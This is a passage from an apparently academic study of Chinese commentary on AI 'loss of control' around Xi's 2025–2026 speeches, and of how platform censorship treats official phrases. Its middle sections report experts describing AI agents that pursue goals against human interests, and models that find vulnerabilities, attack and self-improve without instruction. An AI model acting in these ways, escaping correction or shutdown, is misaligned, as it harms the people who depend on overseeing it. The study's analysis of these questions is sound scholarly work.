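Institutional rank explains somewhat more. These authors work or study at well-known universities or the Party's own school, and state funds supported at least three of the papers. Fudan's report lists advisers from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national institute for electronic standards. Such backing must help an unusual text get published, but it does not explain how far each author went. Weng, a student with almost no personal standing, called for a worldwide freeze on AI functions, while Professor Yang Xiujun kept close to the approved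 vocabulary. All of them have respectable affiliations, so the group includes no outsider whose treatment could be compared with theirs.

Specialist readership seems to explain the differences better. *Marxism Studies* publishes explanations of Party doctrine, and Yang Xiujun's article is one. Readers of a philosophy of science journal, or of a report that combines Sloterdijk with advanced logic, expect speculation and are unlikely to mistake it for policy. Speculation is also easier here because nobody has to decide soon how many votes a superintelligence should have, and none of these writers asks China to stop developing AI.

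The explanation has a weakness, since the Fudan team wrote for a large international conference rather than a closed seminar. Still, few attendees are likely to have worked through the paper's passages on four-valued logic. A better test would be a newspaper column, published in the same month that Xi asked for human control, that made the same case to ordinary readers for giving a superintelligence a vote.

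## Newspaper commentary after the 2025 and 2026 speeches

Three days after the Politburo's second study session on AI, in April 2025, a law professor explained in the *Global Times* that "controllable" meant people must be able to intervene when an AI system behaves unexpectedly, correct it and, if necessary, shut it down. Xinhua's summary of the session contained no such definition. Fifteen months later, in Shanghai, Xi himself spoke of loss of control, and a newspaper series used questions from his speech as headlines. If commentators write about a danger only as frankly as their leaders do, the commentary of July and August 2026 should be franker than that of April 2025.

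### What a signature allows

Outside contributors, many of them academics, write most of the commentary on current affairs in Chinese newspapers. They sign their articles, and a short description of their profession follows the name. Lupano (2025), in *Between the Lines*, a study of Chinese opinion journalism, describes these articles as hybrids, in which a contributor makes an original argument in specialist language but uses politically accepted formulations and stays within the limits of official discourse. Because the contributor takes responsibility for the opinion, it can in theory differ from the newspaper's own. Editors still decide what to print, and they take instructions from their management and from censors. Unsigned editorials state the newspaper's position, and their writers have much less freedom.

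How much signed commentaries differ from editorials depends on the newspaper. Lupano compared two newspapers after the January 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Editorials in the Chinese-language *Global Times* (*Huanqiu Shibao*), which belongs to the *People's Daily* group, criticised the magazine and Western ideas of free speech, and the paper's five signed commentaries took much the same view. Editorials in the more commercial *Beijing News* also kept their distance from the magazine, but its signed contributors blamed the bloodshed on violent extremism rather than the cartoons.

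She also studied AI commentaries from the year after ChatGPT's release (November 2022 to November 2023), 26 from the *People's Daily* website and 47 from *Caixin*, a business magazine. The *People's Daily* commentaries described the risks of AI as manageable and the leadership as managing them. *Caixin*'s contributors often credited the leadership too, but some wrote about mass unemployment or a takeover by machines without presenting the Party as the solution. One wrote that if somebody like Hitler had developed AI in his bunker, humanity could more or less say goodbye to the world. So at least one Chinese magazine published very dark views of AI well before Xi used the word *shikong* (loss of control) about it.

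Lupano warns that nobody can reliably predict how much opinions on a topic will vary. Of her four topics, a Chinese company's purchase of the football club Inter Milan was arguably the least sensitive, yet opinions on it varied the least.

### A definition in the Global Times

*如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* (2025) ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance") is a signed commentary of this kind by Zhang Xin, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. It opens by praising Xi's far-sightedness and citing his sentence that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. It covers the opportunities first, in a paragraph on China's data, industries and huge market.

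Zhang then lists seven risks: biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes, shocks to employment, ethical misconduct "and even" (乃至) technology out of control (技术失控). Zhang says these could disturb the economy and society and might threaten national security and the international order, but does not mention human survival.

Three of the seven, 数据滥用 (misuse of data), 伦理失范 (ethical misconduct) and 技术失控, are the three dangers Xi named in his January 2026 speech, in the same characters. Zhang can't have been quoting that speech, which Xi gave nine months later. Both probably drew on a common stock of four-character terms. Xi may already have used these three behind closed doors in April 2025, but there is no evidence that Zhang would have known.

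Before offering any remedy, Zhang complains that certain Western countries politicise technology and use AI to hold others back, which adds to the uncertainty and the security risks. Zhang then calls for "bottom-line thinking" and preparation before the rain comes. The worst case readers should prepare for therefore includes foreign pressure as well as runaway technology.

Zhang then quotes Xi again, on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in a sentence ending in "safe, reliable and controllable". In Xinhua's summary, this sentence comes directly after the one about unprecedented risks. Zhang places the list of dangers and the bottom-line language between them. Readers therefore reach the second quotation just after reading about technology out of control, and could easily take the emergency systems as Xi's answer to it. The quotation marks are correctly placed, so a careful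 reader can still tell Xi's words from Zhang's.

Then Zhang defines the three adjectives one at a time:

- "Safe" is the bottom-line requirement. It covers defects in the technology, attacks from outside, and misuse.
- "Reliable" means that a system keeps working stably under the conditions it was built for.
- "Controllable" is the leading premise. People keep the upper hand over AI while they develop, deploy, run and update it, so that it doesn't depart from its preset goals. If it behaves in an unintended way or might do harm, they can intervene in time, correct it or terminate it.

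Zhang's definition neatly resolves the ambiguity of "controllable". It puts security against attackers under "safe" and ordinary malfunction under "reliable", and doesn't mention foreign chips or political content. That leaves "controllable" to mean obedience to human operators, nearly the same meaning that TC260 gave it in version 3.0 of its Framework more than a year later.

The definition is Zhang's own, but the article presents it as an explanation of Xi's words. In the published summary, Xi said nothing about termination. An editor would probably have allowed the addition readily, because it makes Xi's phrase clearer and more sensible without contradicting anything he is known to have said. The newspaper's outside contributors also kept to the positions of its editorials, at least in Lupano's much older sample.

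Zhang's closing demand is much weaker than the definition of "controllable". Zhang praises the existing registration of algorithms, the tracking of deepfake and generative AI services, and emergency measures that vary with the level of risk. Zhang says China should keep room for trial and error and explore a combination of binding and non-binding rules. If "controllable" means that people can terminate a system, a regulator could ask every developer to prove that its off switch works, but Zhang doesn't suggest this.

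The *Global Times* and its website had already published other writers on the subject. Wang Yuanfeng's *突破治理困境，构建AI发展"全球护栏"* (2025), which probably appeared a few weeks earlier, described a "superalignment" camp of AI scientists who fear that rapid progress could do irreversible harm to human society. At a forum held by the newspaper's research institute, apparently earlier still, Lü Benfu of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences asked what people should do once AI surpasses them. According to Ma Jun's report on the forum, he said this was what the public feared most, because films had warned that people might become appendages of AI. Zhang therefore didn't need Xi to raise the topic first, but Zhang's article was new in linking it to Xi's adjectives.

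### Human control before the Shanghai speech

Several strong statements about human control appeared in 2026 before Xi spoke in Shanghai. One is the headline of China Daily's 2 March interview with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). The full text of Xi's January speech was not yet public then, and the closest official precedent for the headline was the 2023 Initiative.

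The editor's note explains that concerns about AI agents are growing and that Wu originally spoke to another newspaper, the *China Economic Times*. Wu starts with the limitations of large models, which calculate the most probable output, don't really perceive or understand the physical world, make things up, and struggle with practical tasks in industry. An agent that misunderstands a factory needs human control because it is incompetent, whereas TC260's Framework calls for human control because AI might become too capable.

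The note ends with a disclaimer that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". This disclaimer is routine and doesn't show that the editors found Wu's warning risky. The same sentence appears under a *China Daily* article in which Jia Zifang and Wang Dong conclude that the solution is to govern innovation more intelligently, not to slow it, a view no Chinese editor would need to disown. Lupano says a signature means that the author answers for the opinion, and the disclaimer makes this explicit. It gives the newspaper some protection but doesn't protect Wu.

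Li Zheng went much further in the *Global Times* on 23 June. Li is deputy director of the institute for American studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large think tank in Beijing. In *携手共防AI"切尔诺贝利时刻"* (2026) ("Joining hands to prevent an AI 'Chernobyl moment'"), Li takes the metaphor from the *Financial Times* and quotes no Chinese leader. A year earlier, Weng Chunlu had used Chernobyl as a metaphor for a collapse of social order. Li uses it more narrowly, for a major loss-of-control incident that, with its chain reaction, suddenly destroys society's trust in technological progress.

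Li blames four conditions for the danger. AI's abilities advance faster than institutions, and the same model that helps a programmer repair a system can help an attacker break into it. Companies race because investors expect each model to be stronger than the last. Outsiders depend on those companies to disclose what their models can do. Finally, rivalry between countries displaces cooperation on safety. The United States had recently begun to require tests and security reviews of frontier models before release, and Li criticises it for tying safety to American technological leadership and alliances.

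The remedies are the most specific in any of these newspaper texts. Developers of models above a certain level of ability would publish standardised safety reports. Outside evaluators would check the companies' own tests, regulators would make spot checks, and major models would have to be registered. For high-risk models, users would have to identify themselves and declare their purpose, and the system would log what it did. Li describes this as a move from reviewing content to licensing abilities. That would be a considerable change in China, where regulators had so far aimed their binding rules mainly at political content.

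However, Li rejects "crude" braking and, near the end, plays down the danger named in the title. Li writes that international debate pays too much attention to whether models are self-aware and too little to the more immediate risk that people will misuse them. But a model doesn't need to be self-aware to ignore an instruction to stop, so doubts about machine consciousness don't settle how likely loss of control is. Still, Li wants more from companies than Zhang did, and doesn't rely on Xi to support the argument.

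### People as masters in Qiushi

On 15 July, two days before the speech, the Party journal *Qiushi* published Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"). It seems to be the essay Rebecca Arcesati mentioned in her comments on the speech. Wen Ping is a pen name. Lupano says some Party outlets use pen names for teams of writers who speak for the institution behind the publication. If *Qiushi* did so here, the essay carries more authority than a professor's opinion but less than a leader's speech.

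In the essay, the threat comes from people's own habits, although the title sounds like a demand for obedient AI. People may stop making independent judgements and submit to an algorithm's output. Their work may shrink to labelling data for machines, and they may learn to describe personal growth in "parameters" and see other people as "user profiles". The greatest danger the essay describes is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor question how it works.

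Wen Ping traces the error to Western thinking that measures everything by efficiency. In response, Wen Ping cites Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human abilities, and Chinese classics that distinguish the Way from the implement. In the essay, "human control" means that people set the purposes and keep the ability to judge. Wen Ping describes no AI system that refuses an order. A society could still lose control in this sense with a working off switch on every model, because nobody would want to use the switch. Sun and Wang Jue described a similar reversal in their philosophy article two months earlier.

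This idea of control could be politically awkward, because an official body that allocates school places or loans by algorithm would seem to be an example of what Wen Ping fears. Wen Ping avoids this by placing the duties on companies, platforms and developers, and by calling for better laws, ethics reviews and public education.

Wen Ping writes in *Qiushi* that the more powerful the technology and the more precise the algorithm, the more promptly institutions and rules must keep pace. This anticipates the structure of Xi's sentence on measures against loss of control (*shikong*) quite closely, but the object is different, so a reader who knew only the essay could not have predicted that Xi would say *shikong*. The essay quotes the milder phrase "safe and controllable" from Xi's speech to scientists on 8 July.

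### Xi's questions as headlines

In Shanghai, Xi asked how people should get along with machines that think, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit while the divide keeps widening. None of these questions contains the word "control". Questions are unusual as official phrases because a writer can repeat one word for word without committing to an answer. Xi gave his answers in the speech's four proposals.

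The state broadcaster CCTV showed *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) the day after the speech. The programme's narration repeats the speech's questions and its call for measures to prevent loss of control, but none of the academics and officials who appear in it takes up that call. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University says that the questions are exactly what researchers need to focus on, and later gives languages and cultures that lack representation as an example of people's concerns about AI.

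The *People's Daily* Overseas Edition gave outside experts more room. On 22 July it began a series called "Seeking answers to the questions of our times", with Xi's questions as headlines. The editor's note in the first instalment, People's Daily (2026), says that the four questions came up at the World AI Conference but not who asked them. Xi's name appears in neither the first nor the third instalment. This omission lets the experts answer a question without having to explain what Xi meant by it. Most Chinese readers would know the source anyway, and the newspaper hardly needs to prove its loyalty.

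In the first instalment, on living with thinking machines, Li Dehao of a digital industry institute in Guangdong explains how an AI system could act against people. Some businesses now give agents long-term goals, such as running an operation alone, earning money continuously and improving their own performance. Without constraints on its values, an agent may pursue such a goal in ways that harm human interests. This is close to what safety researchers call misalignment, though Li Dehao doesn't use the word *shikong* (loss of control). Li Dehao also compares AI to a fast-growing baby with immature parents. Zhu Konglin, who works on self-driving cars at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, is calmer and warns against both worship of AI and panic about an "AI threat". Zhu's red line is that AI must serve people and never dominate them.

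The third instalment, of 24 July, is much more direct, although its headline is about ethics. When the reporter asks for the main ethical challenges and specific cases, Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies tells the *People's Daily* that the risk most worth guarding against is AI getting out of control. Zhang says everyone agrees that people must be in charge, but countries are far from agreeing on where they need control, how much of it they need, and how to achieve it. Zhang expects them to agree most easily on preventing extreme risks such as loss of control and the enslavement of humanity.

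Zhang Weiwei's example is autonomous weapons. Machines can already choose and attack targets faster than people can. Governments claim that a person still makes the final decision, but military secrecy makes this almost impossible to verify, and governments could gain an advantage in battle by letting the machine decide. This is a serious danger, but it isn't loss of control in the strict sense, because the weapon may do exactly what its owner wants. People would be giving up control to gain a military advantage, and a better off switch would not prevent that.

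Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, comes closest to discussing loss of control in the strict sense. He divides AI risks into three groups and gives loss of control as his example of an inherent risk, one that arises from the technology itself. Nobody can guarantee that AI will act as people intend. Since the start of 2026, he says, some large models have shown signs of finding security weaknesses, carrying out attacks and even improving themselves without being told to, and people still lack an effective response. Liang's use of "inherent" supports Arcesati's reading of that word in Xi's speech as a hint at misaligned systems, although Liang does not speak for Xi.

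He proposes two remedies for inherent risks. Researchers should learn to explain how large models work, so that the technology becomes "truly" safe and controllable, and the authorities should draw red lines. His model is gene editing, where regulators closed off an area before they knew the consequences. That could support a ban on certain kinds of self-improving AI, but he doesn't say which abilities he would prohibit. For new problems in general, he prefers small, quick steps and advises regulators not to clamp down immediately.

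Liang's hope that AI will be explained is less reassuring than he seems to intend. He points out that the Wright brothers flew long before anyone had a proper theory of flight, and that safe aircraft design depended on that theory. If AI follows the same pattern, people will use powerful systems for a long time before they know how to make them safe. The delay matters more with AI because an early aircraft that failed killed only the few people on board, while failure in a widely used model could affect far more people at once.

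Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the other expert who was asked about ethical challenges, talks about fake content, people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, and emotional attachment to chatbots. He doesn't mention loss of control. So contributors under this headline were free to raise the subject or ignore it, and there is no sign of a prescribed answer.

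### Four questions in a list of achievements

On 13 August the *People's Daily* put the four questions on its front page, and the *Global Times* published an English version the following day. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) opens with all four and then mostly describes Chinese successes, including Kimi K3, an open-source model with 2.8 trillion parameters; a rice-and-fish farming project in Cambodia that tripled farmers' income per hectare; and a mine in Thailand that uses 20 per cent less electricity. It answers the fourth question, on sharing the benefits of AI, at length but barely answers the first, on machines that think.

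Near the top, the article quotes Xi's wish that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI. In CCTV's version of the speech, the sentence just before that one contains the measures to forestall loss of control. The newspaper left this sentence out and didn't mention loss of control anywhere else. It had little use for the phrase in an article meant to celebrate achievements. A ban on the phrase is an unlikely explanation, since CCTV had broadcast it to a domestic audience in July.

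The short passage on risk awareness quotes Xi on AI that is "safe, secure and controllable" and lists the Initiative, the first two versions of the Framework and other official documents. Elsewhere the founder of the chip company Moore Threads calls for "independence and controllability", using the phrase in its older sense of freedom from foreign suppliers. The most specific safety work is a Chinese evaluation that tested 38 language models on 313 high-risk scientific questions. It tests whether a model gives users dangerous knowledge, which is little evidence of whether people can stop the model. The Global Times also promises to make the "bottom line of security clearly visible" but doesn't specify where that line is.

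### Whether the 2026 texts are more concrete

The best of the 2026 texts describe the danger more concretely than Zhang Xin's 2025 article, which put technology out of control at the end of a list and never described it. Liang describes models that attack without instructions, Li Dehao explains how a badly chosen goal could lead to harm, and Zhang Weiwei asks who can check whether a person fired the weapon. But Zhang Xin's article is still the most precise about the word "controllable". Xi had used the word in 2025 without naming a danger, so a commentator who wanted to discuss control had to start by defining the word.

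The later writers also didn't simply quote more. Zhang Xin quotes Xi by name at the start and again at length in the middle, whereas the experts in the *People's Daily* series don't quote him at all. The August article relies most heavily on official language and contains the least about risk. This doesn't mean that quotation makes writing vaguer, because a front-page survey of achievements and an interview with a specialist serve different purposes, and the reporter in the third instalment had explicitly asked for cases.

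It is harder to credit the Shanghai speech with the change. More than three weeks before Xi spoke, Li Zheng wrote about a loss-of-control disaster in the same newspaper as Zhang Xin and made far more specific demands. Liang's writing allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Tsinghua University's summary of his February *China Daily* article (2025) already mentions AI approaching a technological "singularity" and countries working together so that it benefits humanity and does not run out of control. By July 2026 he could add examples, which he dated to the preceding months. The most likely reason for the extra detail is that the models had done more by then. The speech may have had the smaller effect of persuading editors to give the subject a whole page.

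These observations rest on very few texts. Only Zhang Xin's article responds to the 2025 session. Three newspaper texts follow the Shanghai speech, and all three originated at the *People's Daily*, two of them in a single series. Differences between the two years may therefore reflect differences between the two newspapers, or between a commentary and interviews. None of the texts comes from *Caixin* or a similar commercial outlet, where Lupano found the most independent writing on AI, and none shows what editors rejected.

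In this small group, Zhang Xin, Li Zheng and the third instalment all mention loss of control and criticise the United States or the West, but only Zhang Xin names Xi. Zhang Xin objects to technology blockades, Li Zheng to American safety rules, and Liang to Western companies that build first and repair later. An editor worried that an article on runaway AI might reflect badly on Chinese technology could point to these passages in its defence. The criticism may also just be habit, since contributors to the *Global Times* were already using terrorism in Paris to criticise the West in 2015.

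## Bloggers, platform filters and the evidence on deletion

Zhang Xin and the other newspaper contributors had editors who could ask for changes before publication. Bloggers normally have no editor, but their posts go through a platform's keyword filter, may wait for a moderator, and can disappear hours after readers first see them. If official phrases protect anyone, bloggers should benefit most, because no institution vouches for what they write.

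The best evidence on deletion comes from the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who studied Chinese social media between 2011 and 2013. They compared posts that supported the government with posts that criticised it, on subjects other than AI. Their results are old, but they had copies of the deleted posts, so they avoided the usual problem of seeing only the posts that survived.

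### Praise and criticism in 2011

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors removed roughly 13 per cent of posts, most of them within a day.

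A topic's political sensitivity was a poor predictor of whether censors would delete posts about it. Researchers had sorted the topics by sensitivity in advance, and censors deleted 24 per cent of posts in the most sensitive group, 17 per cent in the middle group and 16 per cent in the least sensitive. The middle group included Xi Jinping, who did not yet lead the Party, and the least sensitive included Peking opera and a television talent show.

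Events mattered much more. The team found 87 sudden surges in posts and traced each to an event. Some events had what the team calls "collective action potential", meaning that they involved protests or street gatherings, concerned somebody who had organised protests before, or touched on the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests. During surges about these events, the share of deleted posts rose by 27 percentage points on average. It fell slightly during surges about government policy or other news.

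King and his colleagues then separated posts that supported the state from posts that criticised it. They looked at three events with collective action potential: the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in the city of Fuzhou by a man angry about the demolition of housing. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of each kind of post on these events. They deleted about 10 per cent of each kind on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices.

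One of the deleted posts is unusually similar to the case of a blogger who quotes official language. Ran Jianxin, a local leader, had died in police custody, and his death had set off protests in Lichuan. A blogger wrote that Ran had taken bribes, basing the whole accusation on a county propaganda department's website, which the post cited at the start. The post described the danger of a corrupt official and demanded nothing, but censors quickly removed it. According to the team, they removed it because it was about a man whose death had led to street protests, and it made no difference that the content came from propaganda officials.

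The 2011 data also include posts about a scare that followed the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. A rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people against radiation, and people rushed to buy salt. Posts about the rumour were among the most heavily censored, even though it had nothing to do with the state, while posts about China's decision to pause its own nuclear programme were among the least censored. So people could discuss a dangerous technology and what the government should do about it, but censors stepped in once fear of it led crowds to act.

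An essay on whether AI could escape human control would presumably have counted as policy or news in this scheme. A post about taxi drivers blocking a road to protest against driverless cars would have been much riskier, even if its author condemned the drivers and quoted Xi on the orderly development of AI. King and colleagues think censors judge the event, without working out whether each post might stir people up. Censors might therefore allow the Fudan report's proposal that citizens should protest lawfully against AI systems, because it is an abstract idea, but they would delete a photograph of such a protest.

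### A test with 1,200 posts

The 2011 study had two weaknesses. The team could collect only published posts, though many sites review posts before publishing them. Also, people who praise the government may write differently from its critics in other ways, which could hide an effect of the praise itself.

To deal with both problems, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, wrote their own posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including the three largest microblogging services, and submitted 1,200 posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote posts for and against the government about the same current events, using the same keywords for both sides. Each post was 100 to 200 characters long. The team randomly assigned the posts to the accounts.

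Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Supporting the government had no clear effect. Across twelve events, six estimates showed slightly more censorship of supportive posts and six slightly less, and only one of the twelve was statistically significant.

Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically held at least some posts for review, and these sites held 40 per cent of everything the team submitted. Censors then read the held posts, usually within a day or two, and 63 per cent of them never appeared, so about a quarter of all the team's posts were stopped before publication.

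If anything, the sites' automatic filters held supportive posts for review more often than critical ones. They did so in nine of the twelve comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in two of those. The likely reason is crude keyword matching. Posts that praised a new policy against corruption used the word "corruption" (腐败) more often than posts that attacked the policy, partly because "anti-corruption" (反腐败) contains it. The words most closely associated with review also included "government", "law" and "China", which the Party's admirers need at least as much as its critics do.

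To learn how such systems work, the team set up a private social media site inside China. They bought standard forum software and asked its support staff how to censor posts. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The software could hold posts based on keywords or on the user's internet address, earlier posts, last login or payments to the site. It could therefore hold one person's post and publish an identical one from someone else.

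Government-run sites delayed the largest share of posts, and private companies the smallest. The team thinks this is because a government employee who misses a dangerous post can lose the job at once, while a private company wants as much content on its site as possible. In 2013, a blogger who wrote in official language was therefore most likely to face delays on a government-run site.

This experiment tests quotation only indirectly, because the team varied the attitude of a post and kept its keywords the same. Testing an official phrase would have required varying the words while holding the attitude constant. A post can support the government without using any of its phrases, and a critic can quote Xi to embarrass an official. But the usual theory is that a quotation protects its author by showing loyalty, and in this experiment even open support for the government, a stronger sign of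 loyalty than a borrowed phrase, gave no protection.

Posts that support the leadership may still be slightly less likely to be deleted than critical ones. In December 2013, Xi queued for steamed buns in a Beijing restaurant, setting off an enormous online discussion, much of it about serious matters such as corruption and house prices. King and colleagues collected 82,280 posts about the visit before censors could act. They estimate that censors removed 14 per cent of the posts that supported Xi, 18 per cent of those that criticised him, and 21 per cent of those that only described what happened. The uncertainty ranges for supportive posts (8 to 22 per cent) and critical posts (13 to 22 per cent) overlap, so there may have been no difference between the two.

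### What later researchers dispute

*The Intermingling of State and Private Companies* (Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, 2020) cites several other scholars who have challenged the claim that censors tolerate criticism. Blake Miller found that the platform Weibo censored collective action, political humour and criticism of the government at similar rates. Juha Antero Vuori and Lauri Paltemaa found that keywords about the Party were more likely to be filtered than keywords about opposition or protest, and concluded that the aim was to protect one-party rule.

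If Miller is right, loyal authors may have had more of an advantage on Weibo than the 2013 experiment suggests. King and his colleagues found no benefit from praise partly because critics did so well, and the gap between loyal authors and critics could be wider where critics do badly. Vuori and Paltemaa's result, by contrast, suggests that quoting the Party's own vocabulary is a risk.

*Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) examines how companies decide which users to report to the government, in addition to deleting posts. It concludes that content matters less in this decision than people commonly think, and that controls often focus on who is posting. Quoting official language doesn't change who wrote a post, so it would do little to protect an author the authorities already watch. In an extreme offline example, local officials seized the lawyer in Linyi in 2005 even though he was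 right about national policy.

A well-known commentator and a blogger with forty readers may face different risks when they post the same warning about AI, because the commentator has more to lose and more people watching. The risk to an account run by an AI safety organisation is harder to judge. Its specialist readers make it less likely to start a panic, but repeated posts on one alarming subject would make it easy to notice.

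### How official phrases end up on a blocklist

*Managing the Message* (2017), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, gives the clearest account of how a filter treats official language. The researchers studied WeChat, China's most popular chat app, around the Party Congress of October 2017. They sent the text of news articles to a group chat that contained two North American accounts and one Chinese account. If the Chinese account didn't receive an article, they cut the text down to the smallest set of words that WeChat still blocked.

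WeChat blocked any message that contained every part of a censored combination of words, in any order and however far apart. It did not tell the sender that the message had been blocked.

Under this rule, a message that contains every part of a blocked combination stays blocked whatever else it says, so adding an official phrase can trigger a block but can't prevent one. As a hypothetical example, if the list contained "artificial intelligence", "loss of control" and "Xi Jinping" as a single combination, a message with only the first two would get through, but the same message with "as Xi Jinping has said" added would not. The published examples concern the Congress, not AI.

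In 2017, WeChat blocked some messages that contained official phrases. One blocked combination was the Congress, Xi and the "China dream", his best-known slogan. Another was "socialism with Chinese characteristics", "comprehensive rule of law", "constitution" and "law". A third included the word *biaotai* (declaring one's stand) and the name of Sun Zhengcai, the Party secretary of Chongqing who had just lost his post.

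Ruan and colleagues followed the same filter from September 2017 and found 531 blocked combinations in about two months. Those blocked before the Congress opened included 42 neutral references to Party policy or ideology, all taken from official texts. Some came from Xinhua, whose reports the media had been told to copy. Others, according to Citizen Lab, came from the public WeChat accounts of a regional Party newspaper and a government agency in Guizhou. WeChat carried those sentences when an official account published them but blocked them when an ordinary user pasted them into a group chat.

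Most of the blocks were temporary. WeChat had lifted 14 of the 42 before the Congress began, and by September 2018, almost a year later, it had lifted three quarters of the full list. Sixteen neutral references to Party policy were still blocked then. Timing can therefore matter more than wording, since a platform may block a sentence in the weeks before a Congress that it would allow in an ordinary month. The next Congress is due in 2027.

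A few broad rules did most of the blocking. Ruan and colleagues estimated how many articles each combination would catch from how common its parts were and how long it stayed on the list. The top 66 combinations accounted for about 95 per cent of the estimated total. Most of the others were so specific that a writer would hardly ever trigger one by accident. The risk for a blogger who writes about AI therefore depends mainly on whether one of the few broad rules covers common political words, which nobody outside the company can check.

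The pattern recurred during the coronavirus outbreak. South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* reports that WeChat blocked 51 keyword combinations about official policies that news media in mainland China had already covered, including "centralised quarantine" with "Wuhan lockdown". According to Quartz, Citizen Lab's tests also showed that WeChat's filters blocked state media and screenshots of official announcements, so posting official text as a picture is not a reliable way to get past them.

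Citizen Lab offers two explanations for why WeChat blocked the Party's own language, but can't determine which is right. Tencent, WeChat's owner, may have blocked too broadly because it wanted to be sure of avoiding a reprimand, or the government may have wanted less discussion of any kind. Ruan and colleagues lean towards the company's role, because blocking approved slogans does nothing for the Party's propaganda. They also found that WeChat had blocked the names of Congress delegates and unblocked almost all of them within two days, so the blocking looks like a mistake.

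These results come from group chats during the most sensitive event on the political calendar. Public accounts, where bloggers publish longer articles, are different because WeChat vets articles before publication. Unlike a list of words, a human reviewer can recognize that a quotation is respectful. Human review is therefore the only stage at which an official phrase could help an author, and the 2013 experiment gives little reason to expect that it would help much.

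### Xi's name as a risk of its own

References to Xi made up 31.6 per cent of the combinations that WeChat blocked around the 2017 Congress, more than any other category, and about a third of those still blocked in September 2018. Nearly all the references still blocked by then were critical, for example of his consolidation of power, but at the height of the filtering WeChat also blocked neutral references to him. The South China Morning Post reported that references to Xi again made up more than 30 per cent of the combinations blocked in group chats during the coronavirus outbreak. Some of these were also neutral.

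Platforms work hard to catch insults. VICE's *‘Adolf Xitler’ Among 500 Banned Nicknames for China’s President* describes a leaked 143-page document from Xiaohongshu, an app similar to Instagram, whose moderators identified 564 nicknames and sensitive terms for Xi in two months of 2020. Moderators who do this work have learned to suspect hidden meanings. If a blogger puts Xi's name beside a paragraph about a powerful system that nobody can correct or switch off, a nervous moderator could read it as a comment on Xi, even if the blogger is sincerely writing about AI.

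Names also affect whether anyone can find a post. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) reports more than 60,000 rules that eight platforms used to censor search results. Citizen Lab (2023) calls censorship "hard" when a search returns nothing and "soft" when it returns only sources on an approved list. Censorship about the former premier Li Keqiang rose sharply when he died in October 2023. Citizen Lab's *Chinese Censorship Following the Death of Li Keqiang* (2023) reports that the search engines Baidu and Bing and the platform Weibo had already applied soft censorship to any search that contained his given name. Most platforms treated other senior leaders' names similarly. Firstpost had earlier described searches for members of the Politburo Standing Committee, including Xi, that led to blank pages or state media reports.

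A blog post about Xi's views on AI could therefore stay online but not appear in searches for Xi and AI, because the blogger isn't on the approved list. A search for "AI loss of control" might still find it, unless a separate rule covered that phrase. Checking only whether a post is still online would miss this kind of filtering.

Bloggers therefore have reason to quote "safe, reliable and controllable" without saying who said it. A post without Xi's name can't match any combination that requires his name. Readers who know official language will still recognise the phrase, and the author can show Xinhua's summary to anyone who asks. The *People's Daily* also left out Xi's name when it used his questions as headlines in July 2026, although it didn't need to avoid a filter.

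Leaving out the name also has a drawback, because a reader who doesn't recognise the phrase sees only three ordinary adjectives. A young moderator may well be such a reader. The version most likely to pass the filter is therefore the least likely to impress a person. Whether the filter or the person matters more depends on the platform. In a WeChat group, messages are screened only by the filter, so the name is probably best left out. In a long article that a moderator reads, the two options are more evenly balanced.

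### Who pays for a mistake

The villagers O'Brien and Li described used official language to embarrass officials, who had superiors to worry about. That tactic doesn't work on a keyword list, and a WeChat user whose message vanishes without notice doesn't know there is anyone to complain to.

Platform managers do have superiors to worry about, but their incentives favour deletion. In August 2017 the CAC, the internet regulator, announced an investigation of Weibo, Tencent and Baidu over content that endangered security and social order, and it fined them in September. A company can lose money or its licence if it lets a dangerous post through, whereas deleting a loyal post loses it a little traffic and annoys a user. Competition weakens this incentive somewhat. Ruan and colleagues note that companies have sometimes defied government directives to attract users from their rivals.

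Regulators have also made users responsible. Citizen Lab summarises four sets of rules that the CAC issued in August and September 2017:

- Owners of public accounts had to give their identity documents, organisation and mobile number, and companies were to set up credit ratings tied to the accounts.
- Sites were to rate people who commented and blacklist serious offenders, and the government was to keep a credit file on them.
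- Forums had to refuse anyone who did not register under a real name.
- Members of chat groups, and the companies that ran them, had to follow "correct guidance" and promote socialist core values.

These were the rules in 2017, and later versions may differ. Bloggers think about more than a single post because a rating builds up over months, and losing an account means losing its readers and archive. One respectful quotation probably counts for little against that record. The rules on "correct guidance" are also so vague that an author can't tell in advance whether a gloomy essay breaks them. King and colleagues heard about similar uncertainty from people in the industry, and suggest that it may be useful to the authorities because people are easier to keep from approaching the limits of a vague rule than those of a clear one.

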